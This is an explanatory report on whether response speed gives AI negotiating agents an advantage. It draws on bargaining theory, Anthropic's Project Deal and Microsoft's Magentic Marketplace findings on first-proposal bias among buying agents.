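# Speed advantages when AI agents negotiate on behalf of users

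## What does it mean for one negotiating agent to be faster than another?

In commerce, an AI agent is software that makes and accepts offers for a person or firm, which economists call its principal. Most current agents run on a large language model. When both sides of a sale delegate, the buyer's agent and the seller's agent trade offers until one accepts or walks away. They may message each other directly or through a marketplace. Principals use agents for much the same reasons they would hire a human broker. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives three: the agent's time may cost less than the principal's, the agent may be better at the task, or the principal may want to hide who is buying.

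In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a market among its San Francisco staff in which its Claude models did all the haggling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes one listing, a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair. The seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. Suppose the buyer would have paid up to $80 and the seller would have accepted as little as $30. Those limits are their reservation prices, and the $50 between them is the surplus. Any price between the limits leaves both people better off than no sale, so the agents are bargaining only over how to split the $50. At $65, the seller gets $35 of the surplus and the buyer gets $15.

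A faster agent might win its principal more of that $50. It might also get the bike when a slower agent misses it, which is a different kind of gain with different causes.

### Where the time goes

Latency is the time from an event, such as an incoming offer, until the agent's response reaches the other side. For a language-model agent, it has five parts, the longest of which takes roughly a million times as long as the shortest.

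Carrying messages between agents is the smallest source of delay. *LLM-X* (2026) tested an exchange that passes offers between personal agents and recorded average delays of 1 to 7 milliseconds with five to twelve agents connected. Messages that cross the public internet take longer, but still well under a second.

Next the model has to read its prompt. Epoch AI, a research group, timed how long several OpenAI and Anthropic models took to produce their first token (a word or piece of a word) with reasoning switched off. Its fitted curves imply a base time of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 seconds for the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models, including network time and queueing. The base time is an extrapolation, since the shortest prompts were about 50,000 tokens. At a prompt length of 100,000 tokens, each further 10,000 added 0.07 to 0.22 seconds. A haggling message is a few dozen words, so its length hardly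 matters, but a long catalogue or a year of correspondence with a supplier would add a second or two.

Generating the reasoning and the reply usually takes longer, and the time varies far more. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, gives an output speed of about 62 tokens a second. At that rate, a reply of 100 tokens takes 1.6 seconds, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand take another 32 seconds. How much the model reasons depends largely on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it wrote eleven times as many tokens at the highest effort level as at the lowest on the same set of tests. At low effort, the first token of an answer arrived after 2.27 seconds. Paying more can also increase speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a fast mode for Claude Opus 5 that runs at about 2.5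 times the standard rate.

Timings from an actual bargaining game are consistent with this, though the models are older. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an AI helper for people negotiating live, with its reasoning capped at 2,048 tokens. The helper answered in 10.55 seconds on average with Gemini 2.5 Flash but needed more than 40 seconds with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, a delay the paper calls impractical for a real-time game.

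How long a tool call takes, such as looking up what similar bikes sold for, depends on the service that handles it, so there is no typical duration. Each call that needs the previous call's result also adds another round of reading and writing by the model. An agent that makes three such lookups one after another and then answers goes through four rounds. At 2.27 seconds each, they take about nine seconds, not counting the lookups.

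Waiting for the user's approval can delay an agent more than anything else. If a user takes ten minutes to notice a request, the difference between a two-second model and a forty-second one matters little. In Project Deal the agents never went back to their users for approval, although Anthropic added that this was not how it thinks agents should work in the real world. The company is still weighing how often an agent should check back, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report of a Financial Times story. The quickest agent in practice may therefore be the one whose user has given it the most authority, a choice that is more about risk than hardware.

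### Five ways that speed can pay

One agent can be faster than another by getting its offer in first. Suppose a buyer advertises for a folding bike and two sellers have similar ones. If the buyer's agent accepts the first tolerable offer, a seller whose agent answers in two seconds beats one whose agent takes three. Only the agent's speed relative to its rival matters. The advantage disappears if the buyer's agent waits for both offers and compares them, and it grows if the buyer's agent has a first-proposal bias, a tendency to accept the first offer regardless of what comes later.

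In a two-party negotiation with no rivals, one agent is faster than the other if it needs less time to make a counteroffer after rejecting an offer. This speed can matter when delay hurts either side, for example because the buyer needs the bike for Monday or the seller is paying for storage. If neither side loses anything by waiting, countering faster gives no advantage.

For most purchases, a few seconds make no noticeable difference to either side, and the number of rounds may matter more than the length of each. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language-model agents bargain over supply contracts. The agents closed 98.9% of deals and realised 95.4% of the available surplus, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the study's theoretical benchmark. When the study applied a penalty for delay, the agents' share of the surplus fell to 66.2%, while the benchmark's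 was 96.4%. Faster chips would not have helped, because the loss came from the number of offers the agents exchanged.

One agent can be faster than another by acting on news before a posted price changes. Suppose a shop lists refurbished folding bikes at $65 and the maker announces that it is ending production. The shop's price is now a stale quote, meaning a price that news has made wrong but the shop has not yet withdrawn. A buyer's agent that reads the announcement first can take the bikes at $65, and the shop loses what it would have earned by repricing. Traders call this sniping. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) describes how high-frequency trading turned such tiny timing differences into a source of profit. Only relative speed matters, because the agent has to act before other buyers who want the same stale price and before the seller withdraws it.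 Sniping requires no haggling, only a posted price that anyone can accept.

*Moving last before a deadline.* If a seller closes bidding at noon, a bid that lands one second before noon leaves the other bidders no time to answer. An agent with a latency of twenty seconds can do this as well as one with a latency of two, provided it starts earlier and, above all, its latency is predictable. Being faster than a rival matters only when the agent wants to react to something in the closing seconds, because a twenty-second agent is then too late and a two-second agent may not be. Long messages can also use up the time. In the simulations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), each message took up time at a speaking pace of 150 words a minute, so a 75-word reply used thirty seconds.

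One agent can be faster than another by handling more negotiations at once. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent can solicit and compare many quotes in parallel, at far lower cost than a person could. If sellers of comparable bikes quote prices spread evenly between $30 and $80, the lowest of *n* independent quotes averages 30 + 50/(*n* + 1) dollars. One quote averages $55, the best of four averages $40, and the best of nine averages $35. The gain comes from running many conversations in parallel, and replying faster adds nothing as long as the agent collects the quotes while they are still valid. The first few quotes bring most of the savings, and going from nine to twenty-four saves only another $3.

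The first and third of these can set off a race for speed, because any lead is useful and a rival can always take it back. Parallel search gives no such reason to cut response times by milliseconds. The claim that "fast agents get better deals" is therefore unclear unless the speaker says which mechanism they mean.

### Speed is not skill

An agent may also do better because its model bargains better. Project Deal separates this capability gap from speed, because its marketplace software called on agents in random order and an agent gained nothing by answering sooner. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. The same buyer paid $65 for the folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. On the reservation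 prices assumed above, the seller's part of the surplus drops from $35 to $8. Smaller models are usually faster, so in an ordinary market the person Haiku represented might have got a worse deal despite having the faster agent.

Writing about agent markets often blurs speed and capability. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) coined the term "high-frequency negotiation" in *Virtual Agent Economies*, by analogy with high-frequency trading. They think people may come to want their assistants to haggle at ever higher frequency, and that this could widen inequality. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence they cite for unequal deals concerns assistants of unequal capability, and the part about frequency is conjecture. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) also cites early evidence that the less capable agent predictably loses. It discusses, as one remedy, using credentials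 so that agents deal only with others of similar capability. That might narrow a capability gap, but it would not help a seller whose offer arrived a second late.

### Two meanings of fairness

People who call a negotiated outcome unfair may mean that one side took too much of the surplus. By that standard, a price of $55 for the bike, which gives each side $25, is fairer than $38 or $65. They may also mean that the outcome depended on something irrelevant to the deal, such as a half-second of network delay because one side's server was farther from the marketplace. Relevant factors include the bike's condition and the buyer's need for it.

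A sale can split the surplus evenly and still have an arbitrary outcome. Suppose the buyer pays $55 to the seller whose message arrived first, while a second seller with a better bike would have taken $50. The $50 of surplus in the completed sale splits evenly, but the second seller lost only because their message arrived later, and the buyer paid more for a worse bike. The split can also be uneven without being arbitrary, as when a seller with three eager buyers takes most of the surplus.

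Asking the principals may not reveal either problem. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced. Anthropic reports average ratings of 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, even though Haiku's principals had done measurably worse.

### How much of this is happening

In late 2026, AI agents negotiate deals for real money, but mostly with only one party using an agent. The clearest deployments are in corporate purchasing. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as firms whose AI negotiators handle supplier deals at scale, on binding terms. These deployments show that large companies will let software commit them to deals. They are weaker evidence about negotiation between two agents, since the agents described act for the purchasing firm.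 For consumers, the car-buying service CarEdge offers automated negotiation with dealers. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, treats it as an open question whether businesses will deal fairly with a buyer who negotiates through software.

Markets with agents on both sides are still pilots. Project Deal involved 69 employees, and the run that counted produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September, with employees' agents trading books across six offices. Research runs are much larger. PYMNTS also describes an MIT-led competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, though no goods changed hands. Several commercial products already bring different people's agents together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions group carts at the delivery firm DoorDash and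 shared channels in the workplace app Slack, where the agents share a resource and do not haggle over a price.

On December 4, *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described a personal assistant playing three dealerships' sales agents off against each other, a scene it still placed in "the near future". *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) calls true multi-agent systems "still in their infancy", but predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where agents have an advantage in speed or cost.

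*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists existing protocols that let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but finds none that determines who gets an item when several agents want it. Where nobody has chosen such a rule, the default is likely to be first come, first served.

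## Does bargaining theory say that the faster side gets the better deal?

Bargaining theory says that the faster side gets the better deal, provided that waiting leaves the bargainers worse off. Suppose the two agents haggling over the bike have no rivals and $50 of surplus to divide. In the standard model, the side that loses less by refusing an offer gets the larger share, and an agent that can counter quickly loses less. The model's prediction is hard to believe for ordinary purchases, where a few seconds of delay make almost no difference.

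### Alternating offers

In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two parties divide a surplus of size 1. Party 1 proposes a split. Party 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or makes a counteroffer one round later, and they can alternate for as long as they want. Delay reduces the value of a deal. To a party with a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar agreed next round is worth 90 cents now. Both parties know the surplus and both discount factors, d1 and d2, and neither believes a threat that the other would not want to carry out.

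Let x be the share that party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that party 2 keeps when it proposes. If party 2 refuses, it can get y one round later, which is worth d2·y now. Party 1 therefore offers exactly that much and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − d2·y

When party 2 proposes, it offers party 1 exactly d1·x for the same reason:

y = 1 − d1·x

Putting the second equation into the first gives the opener's share:

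x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

*Information Bargaining* (2025) states Rubinstein's theorem in this form. Party 2 accepts the first offer, so neither party makes a counteroffer, but the possibility of making one determines the split.

The two equations describe a stable outcome, but they don't rule out others. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that no others exist. Let m be the least that party 1 could get by opening in any equilibrium, and M the most that party 2 could get by opening. Party 2 accepts anything above d2·M, so m is at least 1 − d2·M. Party 1 can refuse an offer and collect at least d1·m a round later, so M is at most 1 − d1·m. Together these imply m is at least (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2). The same argument with "most" and "least" swapped shows that party 1 cannot get more than that.

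If both discount factors are 0.9, the opener gets 52.6% of the surplus. The bike sells for $56.32 if the seller's agent opens and for $53.68 if the buyer's agent does. Patience matters more than opening first. If the buyer's discount factor drops to 0.8 and the seller's stays at 0.9, a seller who opens gets 71.4%, and the price rises to $65.71.

The advantage of making the first offer disappears as rounds get shorter. Each party's discount factor is d = exp(−r·T), where T is the length of a round and r is the rate at which delay reduces the deal's value to that party (r1 for party 1, r2 for party 2). As T shrinks, both discount factors approach 1 and party 1's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2), regardless of who makes the first offer. With both factors at 0.99, making the first offer changes the price of the bike by only 25 cents.

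### Unequal response times

Rubinstein's rounds all have the same length, so neither party is faster. To bring in speed, let party 1 need a time T1 to make a counteroffer after refusing, and party 2 a time T2. A party that refuses has to wait out its own response time before it can propose anything. The fraction of the deal's value that survives party i's refusal is then ai = exp(−ri·Ti), and the same two equations hold with a1 and a2 in place of d1 and d2. The opener's share becomes

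x = (1 − a2)/(1 − a1·a2)

and as both response times shrink in proportion, it tends to

r2·T2/(r1·T1 + r2·T2).

This agrees with the limit that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein derive for equal rounds, when each party's rate per round is set to ri·Ti. It also fits an earlier result. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a version in which the parties are impatient with one in which talks may break down. As the pressure to agree becomes negligible, both versions approach John Nash's bargaining solution, which is an equal split if each party only wants as much money as possible. The formula above also gives an equal split when both sides have the same rate and response time.

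The formula depends on slowness and impatience only through their product, so an agent that takes twice as long to counter is in the same position as one whose principal is twice as impatient. Muthoo (1999) concludes more generally in *The Rubinstein Model* that bargaining power depends on the relative size of the two sides' haggling costs, not their absolute size. If both agents double their speed, the split doesn't change. Each side would still have a reason to buy faster tools, so response times could also set off a race, as long as waiting is costly.

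Suppose the deal may collapse at any moment while the agents talk, at an average rate of once a minute, leaving both sides with nothing. Agent A needs 2 seconds to make a counteroffer and agent B needs 8. When A refuses an offer, it runs a 3.3% risk of losing the deal before its counteroffer arrives, and B runs a 12.5% risk. The formula gives A 81% of the surplus if A opens and 79% if B opens. The table adds other response times for B.

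| A's response time | B's response time | A's share if A opens | A's share if B opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| 2 seconds | 8 seconds | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| 2 seconds | 40 seconds | 96.7% | 93.5% |

Being four times as fast adds about 30 percentage points to a side's share here, while making the first offer adds less than 3. The price is about $70 if A is selling the bike and about $40 if A is buying it.

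The example is extreme, since only 37% of deals would survive a minute's wait. That might be true of an underpriced concert ticket with many buyers watching, but not of an old folding bike. The model also treats response times as fixed, but a slower agent could shorten its own without faster hardware by drafting answers to likely offers while the other side is thinking.

A good alternative elsewhere also protects the slower side. In the example, a slow buyer gets about $9 of the $50. Suppose the buyer could get an equally good bike from a shop for $60, a gain of $20. By Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's analysis of such outside options, the fast seller then has to let the buyer gain $20, and the price falls from about $70 to $60. An alternative worth less than $9 to the buyer would not affect the price. This result assumes that a party can walk away only after refusing an offer. Shaked found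 that if a party can also leave right after the other side refuses its offer, there are several equilibria, and in some of them a "final offer" is a credible threat. Shaked had in mind traders who close binding deals quickly by telephone, and agents exchanging messages are probably closer to that than to two people bargaining face to face.

### When waiting costs almost nothing

If there is no risk of the talks collapsing, delay costs only the lost interest. On a surplus of $100 at 10% a year, an eight-second delay costs about 0.00025 cents, and losing a whole cent would take almost nine hours. Yet the formula still gives the agent with the 2-second response time 80% of the surplus, which is $30 more than an even split. This is because the interest rate cancels out, leaving only the ratio of the two response times, 2 to 8.

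Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that this can fail when the parties can split a dollar only into whole cents and both discount factors are above 0.99. Any division can then be an equilibrium. Suppose both parties expect a 70:30 split, and the one due 70 cents demands 71. The other can accept 29 cents now or refuse and get 30 cents a round later. Waiting costs that party less than a third of a cent, while accepting costs it a whole cent, so it refuses. The same reasoning applies to a 20:80 split or a 99:1 split. The parties' expectations determine the split, and a small difference in speed has no effect.

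The three economists doubted that this objection mattered much in practice, because it applies only if bargainers measure their own impatience more finely than they measure money, and they judged that the reverse is usually true. That is reasonable for people, who notice a cent but could not say whether their discount factor is 0.9999 or 0.99999. It is less reassuring for software, which can calculate a discount factor to fifteen decimal places while prices are still set in cents, although agents built on language models may not make that calculation.

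The same arithmetic shows roughly when speed should matter. With response times of 2 and 8 seconds and a $50 surplus, every whole-cent split is an equilibrium if the deal collapses less than once in about eleven hours of waiting, so the theory doesn't predict a better deal for the faster side. At one collapse a minute, refusing an offer puts a noticeable part of each side's share at risk, and the predicted advantage holds. Most consumer purchases look closer to the eleven-hour case. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* similarly suggests that in its own experiments, where a round takes seconds, the discount factor is more naturally read as a risk of breakdown than as literal impatience.

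An agent's running costs complicate this, because another round of model calls costs about the same whether the deal is worth $50 or $50,000. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each party pays a fixed cost for every period without agreement. If the side making the first offer has the lower cost, it takes the entire surplus, and if it has the higher cost, it keeps only an amount equal to the other side's cost. Taken literally, this model implies that a difference of a few cents in what two agents pay for a reply would decide who gets all or nearly all of the $50. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and when the costs are also small, some of these involve refused offers and delay.

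Evidence from people supports the theory's prediction of who gets the better deal more than its prediction of how much better. In *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022), people alternated offers within a single laboratory session, so the bargaining itself took almost no time. In the main treatment, each refusal delayed one person's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and carried a 25% chance of ending the negotiation. The people facing weekly delays had a clear advantage, as the model predicts, but around half of all opening proposals were equal splits. When the experimenters delayed everyone's payment by a further week, so that nobody could be paid at once, the advantage in opening proposals disappeared. The advantage seems to come from wanting money today, which a difference of a few seconds would not affect.

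The field evidence is more limited. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises a study by Matthew Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. Kim and colleagues cite the same study and consider such field evidence "at best only weakly favorable" to the theory. In any case, patient buyers are willing to wait and may be slow to answer.

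### Silence as a sign of strength

The results so far assume that each side knows the other's limit. Hagglers usually don't, and in that case a slow answer can help. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, builds on work by Anat Admati and Motty Perry to show how. A seller who would take $30 for the bike gains more from a sale than one who would refuse anything below $60, and so loses more by waiting. Any seller can claim that the bike means a lot to them, but a long enough silence is more convincing because the eager seller would lose too much by waiting that long.

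In the equilibrium that Cramton constructs, neither side makes an offer at first. As time passes, each becomes more pessimistic about the surplus, since a party with much to gain would already have made an offer. Eventually the less patient side makes an offer, and its timing reveals that side's limit. The other side either accepts immediately or waits again to show that its own gain is small. If it waits, it then makes a counteroffer, which the first side accepts. The parties trade whenever there is a surplus, after at most two offers, but they lose some of its value by waiting.

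Cramton's equations also show how long a buyer must stay silent before countering. Let G be the gap between the seller's limit and the limit of a buyer who would only just refuse the seller's offer. When the minimum time between offers is very short, a buyer with a smaller gap, g, has to wait about ln(G/g)/r. Showing that g is half of G therefore takes 0.69/r. That is 42 seconds if talks collapse at an average rate of once a minute, and almost seven years if the only loss from delay is 10% annual interest. A pause is credible only if it puts something at risk, so an agent that waits forty seconds over an ordinary purchase has proved very little.

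Forcing both sides to bargain quickly can hurt the side that knows less, however fast its own software is. Cramton describes a result by Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson for the case where only the buyer's limit is secret and neither side can delay. As the time between offers shrinks, the seller loses all bargaining power and its offers quickly fall to its own reservation price. The buyer has no reason to accept $60 now if a lower offer will arrive a moment later. The result assumes that the buyer's strategy does not depend on the history of the talks. Admati and Perry showed in 1987 that the outcome changes if the parties can delay their offers, and that some delay then remains even when the minimum time between offers shrinks to zero.

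These models don't imply that a slow agent has an advantage. A fast agent can always pause, and if the other side knows that an agent is slow, it learns nothing from that agent's silence. Cramton also stresses that this equilibrium is one of a continuum, so it describes only one way that rational parties might behave.

A long pause can signal weakness. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) reports bargaining experiments with people in which buyers rejected an offer more slowly the more surplus they were giving up. A slow rejection therefore suggests that the buyer values the item highly. Sellers can exploit this, so buyers have a reason to disguise their timing. A language-model agent might leak information in the same way if it reasons for longer over tempting offers. Sending every reply after the same interval would hide this, but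 every reply would then be as slow as the slowest.

### What language models do when one of them opens

Two 2026 studies varied which agent made the first offer, but neither varied how fast the agents replied. In the main experiment of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against a copy of itself over a quantity and a payment. The buyer made the first offer in half of the 2,160 negotiations and the seller in the other half. Both agents knew the two discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 and came in four combinations.

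Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, a difference of 1.3 points. Rubinstein's formula predicts a much larger advantage from opening for those four combinations, about 8 points on average. The comparison is rough because the sellers in the experiment did not know how much demand the buyer faced.

The announced discount factors affected buyers' shares much more than who opened did. The design explained only about 15% of the variation in those shares, and the discount factors accounted for 90% of that explained variation, against 0% for who opened. With a factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, buyers got 40.2%, compared with about 13% in the theoretical benchmark. With the factors reversed, they got 70.9%, compared with about 91%. The models' results moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split. If the models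 treated a slow response time as they treated announced impatience, the 80:20 split in the worked example would probably be much closer to even.

A principal can also change an agent's patience by editing its prompt, regardless of how much delay actually matters to the principal. In the formula, telling an agent to bargain as if delay mattered less has the same effect on its share as giving it faster tools. In the experiment, prompting for more patience did not always help. When the principal's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if the prompt said 0.9. When the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine did better as buyers if the prompt made them less patient than their principal. The other side knew the prompted figure and had no reason to doubt it, which would rarely be true in a real negotiation.

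The other study looked at anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull the final price towards it. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, introduced a set of simulated markets called AgoraBench. In one of them, language-model agents haggled over a camera. The seller opened at $550 in one condition and at $520 in another, and in a third the buyer named the first price. These are the average prices that Oh and colleagues report for three buying agents, all several generations old:

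| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

All three buyers paid $5 to $15 less when the seller opened with a lower price. Two of them paid even less when they made the first offer. The paper suggests that buyers may have a first-mover advantage, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid the most when it went first, perhaps because it opened too high, so going first helps only if the agent opens with a good price.

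Anchoring has a different cause from the opener's advantage in Rubinstein's model, where the opener gains because the other side would have to wait a round if it refused. An anchor changes what the other side regards as a reasonable price, so it can work even if waiting does that side no harm. It does not depend on speed either. When the seller's first price fell from $550 to $520, the order of play stayed the same and only the number changed. A faster agent could set the anchor if either side were free to make the first offer and it did so before the other. In most online sales, however, the listing sets the first price before any buyer's agent arrives.

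## Do buying agents simply take the first offer that arrives?

Most of the buying agents that Microsoft tested in 2025 took the first offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* and found that agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of purchases. The researchers concluded that a business may gain more from answering faster than from improving its offer. Their results don't establish this, because the competing offers may well have been equally good. Later studies of AI shoppers suggest that stronger models choose a better offer over an earlier one when they have both, but it is less clear that they wait long enough to receive both.

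### A market with agents on both sides

Each customer in the simulation has an assistant agent, and each business has a service agent. Bansal and colleagues created two kinds of market, one for Mexican restaurants and one for home contractors. The small version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. For example, one customer wants a crispy flautas plate at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. For each customer, the researchers generated several businesses that sell the right items at different prices, but only some have the right amenities.

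The agents can take five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. A search returns only names and descriptions, so a customer's agent has to write to businesses to learn their prices and amenities. A business replies with text or with an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying. According to Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, part of the software's documentation, agents have to fetch their messages to see replies.

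The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity and 0 otherwise. P is the price paid. If a flautas plate costs $11 on average, V is $22. Buying it for $11 at a restaurant with both amenities gives a utility of $11, and buying it there for $9 gives $13. Buying it for $9 at a restaurant without live music gives -$9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. The researchers told each customer's agent the average total price of the items and instructed it to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

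The customers' agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open-weight models, though not every test included every model. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times. All of these models are at least a year old.

### How often the first offer won

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web summary of the study, gives the share of purchases that went to the first, second and third proposals to arrive:

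| Buyer's model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A sixth model, Qwen3-14b, scored zero in every column, probably because it seldom managed to complete a payment.

Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but their mildest case falls well below that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

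All of these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model probably made about fifteen purchases per market, and a share of 6.7% would be a single purchase. With fifteen purchases, the ratio of first to third can be at most 14 to 1, and it is undefined if the third proposal never wins. Across the five models in the table, about 69 purchases went to the first business to answer, 3 to the second and 3 to the third, which makes the ratio of first to third 23 to 1.

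The samples are too small to measure the size of the advantage precisely, but it is probably not due to luck. In the study's weakest result, the agent picked the first of three proposals nine times out of fifteen. An agent choosing at random would pick the first proposal that often or more only about 3% of the time.

A separate test used three businesses that were identical except for their position in the search results. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4b favoured the third business, which got 57.1% of its restaurant choices and 66.7% of its contractor choices. The stronger models' even choices are compatible with a preference for the first offer, because an agent that wrote to all three businesses and paid whichever answered first would also choose each position equally often if the replies arrived in random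 order.

### Did the buyers lose anything?

Bansal and colleagues describe the businesses in the search-position test as identical, but they do not say whether the competing proposals in the arrival test were identical, or how much welfare customers lost in that test. The proposals were probably identical, since a test of arrival order would normally hold everything else equal. If so, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first offer, and the test measured how agents break ties rather than whether they pass over a better offer that arrives later. Bansal nevertheless summed up the result as "speed beats quality" in a Microsoft talk on *Magentic Marketplace*.

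That could still be right, depending on how the agents chose the first offer. If they read three equal offers and took the top one, a small discount on another might have won the sale. If they paid before reading the others, no discount could have helped. Bansal believes they paid first, and said in the talk that they "never even looked at the alternatives".

The distinction matters less to sellers, because the fastest of several equal sellers gets the sale either way, but it could matter a lot to buyers. In the earlier folding-bike example, an agent that takes the first of four quotes pays $15 more on average than one that waits for the lowest.

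The simulation also included markets where the offers differed. In one condition, agents started with the three businesses that best matched the customer's request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare and beat a random choice among all the businesses with the right items and amenities. An agent that took the first suitable offer regardless of price should do no better than that random choice, so either these agents compared prices or the shortlist had already removed the expensive businesses.

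The other result suggests that favouring early proposals can harm customers. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that an agent with a longer list writes to more unsuitable businesses, so the earliest proposals are more likely to be poor, and a bias towards them leads to a bad purchase. If they are right, first-proposal bias does the most damage in large markets, where an agent's ability to search should be most useful.

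This is only a hypothesis, and GPT-4o's results fit it poorly. GPT-4o took the first proposal every time in the table above, yet it lost the least from longer lists. This may be because it contacted few businesses however many it found. According to Microsoft, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than a hundred messages per customer with the longest list, and its welfare score still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. Long prompts full of irrelevant replies could explain much of that decline without any bias towards early offers.

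### Why an agent might stop at one offer

Agents may accept anything good enough, which economists call satisficing. In Microsoft's market this would go against the instruction to find the lowest price. But the agents also knew the average price, and a suitable offer below it may have looked like a bargain.

Some agents stop searching early even when all the options are already available. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5-mini searched for a gel moisturizer, opened the first result and bought it for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also looked at the other options and bought a better match for $13.45.

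Newer models can also do this. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in online shops that try to steer them, and in its hardest tasks the best product is far down the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running at high effort, failed 50 attempts at these tasks, each time stopping on page 1 of 88 and buying a product that met the request but was not the best available. *CAVEAT* points out that stopping early is reasonable when the first results are an unbiased sample of what is on sale. The first offers to arrive are a biased sample, because they come from whichever sellers answer fastest.

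Another possible cause is that the software lets an agent pay too soon. The *Agents* page of Microsoft's documentation shows the customer's agent running in a loop, where the model chooses one action at each step and the software carries it out. The published loop has no rule that makes the agent wait for replies from every business it has written to. The businesses' agents run in loops of their own, checking for messages and pausing when there are none, so their replies can arrive at different times.

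Suppose an agent writes to three restaurants, and only one has replied when it first fetches its messages. It can pay that restaurant or fetch again, and it may have no information about whether another reply is coming. If it pays, a restaurant whose proposal arrives one second later loses the sale, even if its price was lower. The length of the delay matters because a slower restaurant still has a chance if its proposal arrives before the fetch.

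The agent may also favour whatever comes earlier in its prompt. If all three proposals come back in a single fetch, the oldest may well be listed first, and a model that favours the first option it reads will choose it. A lead of a millisecond would then help as much as a lead of a minute. The search-position test is evidence against this explanation, although it used a list of business descriptions rather than priced offers.

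### Listing order and newer models

Several other studies measure how the order of options affects AI shoppers. They give the model every option from the start, so they test the effect of reading order but not of waiting for offers.

Order matters most when nothing else distinguishes the options. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between two software tools. When both descriptions were neutral, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude favoured the second and picked the first in only 21%. Reading order is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal about 14 times out of 15 in Microsoft's market, though the two studies may have used different versions of Claude.

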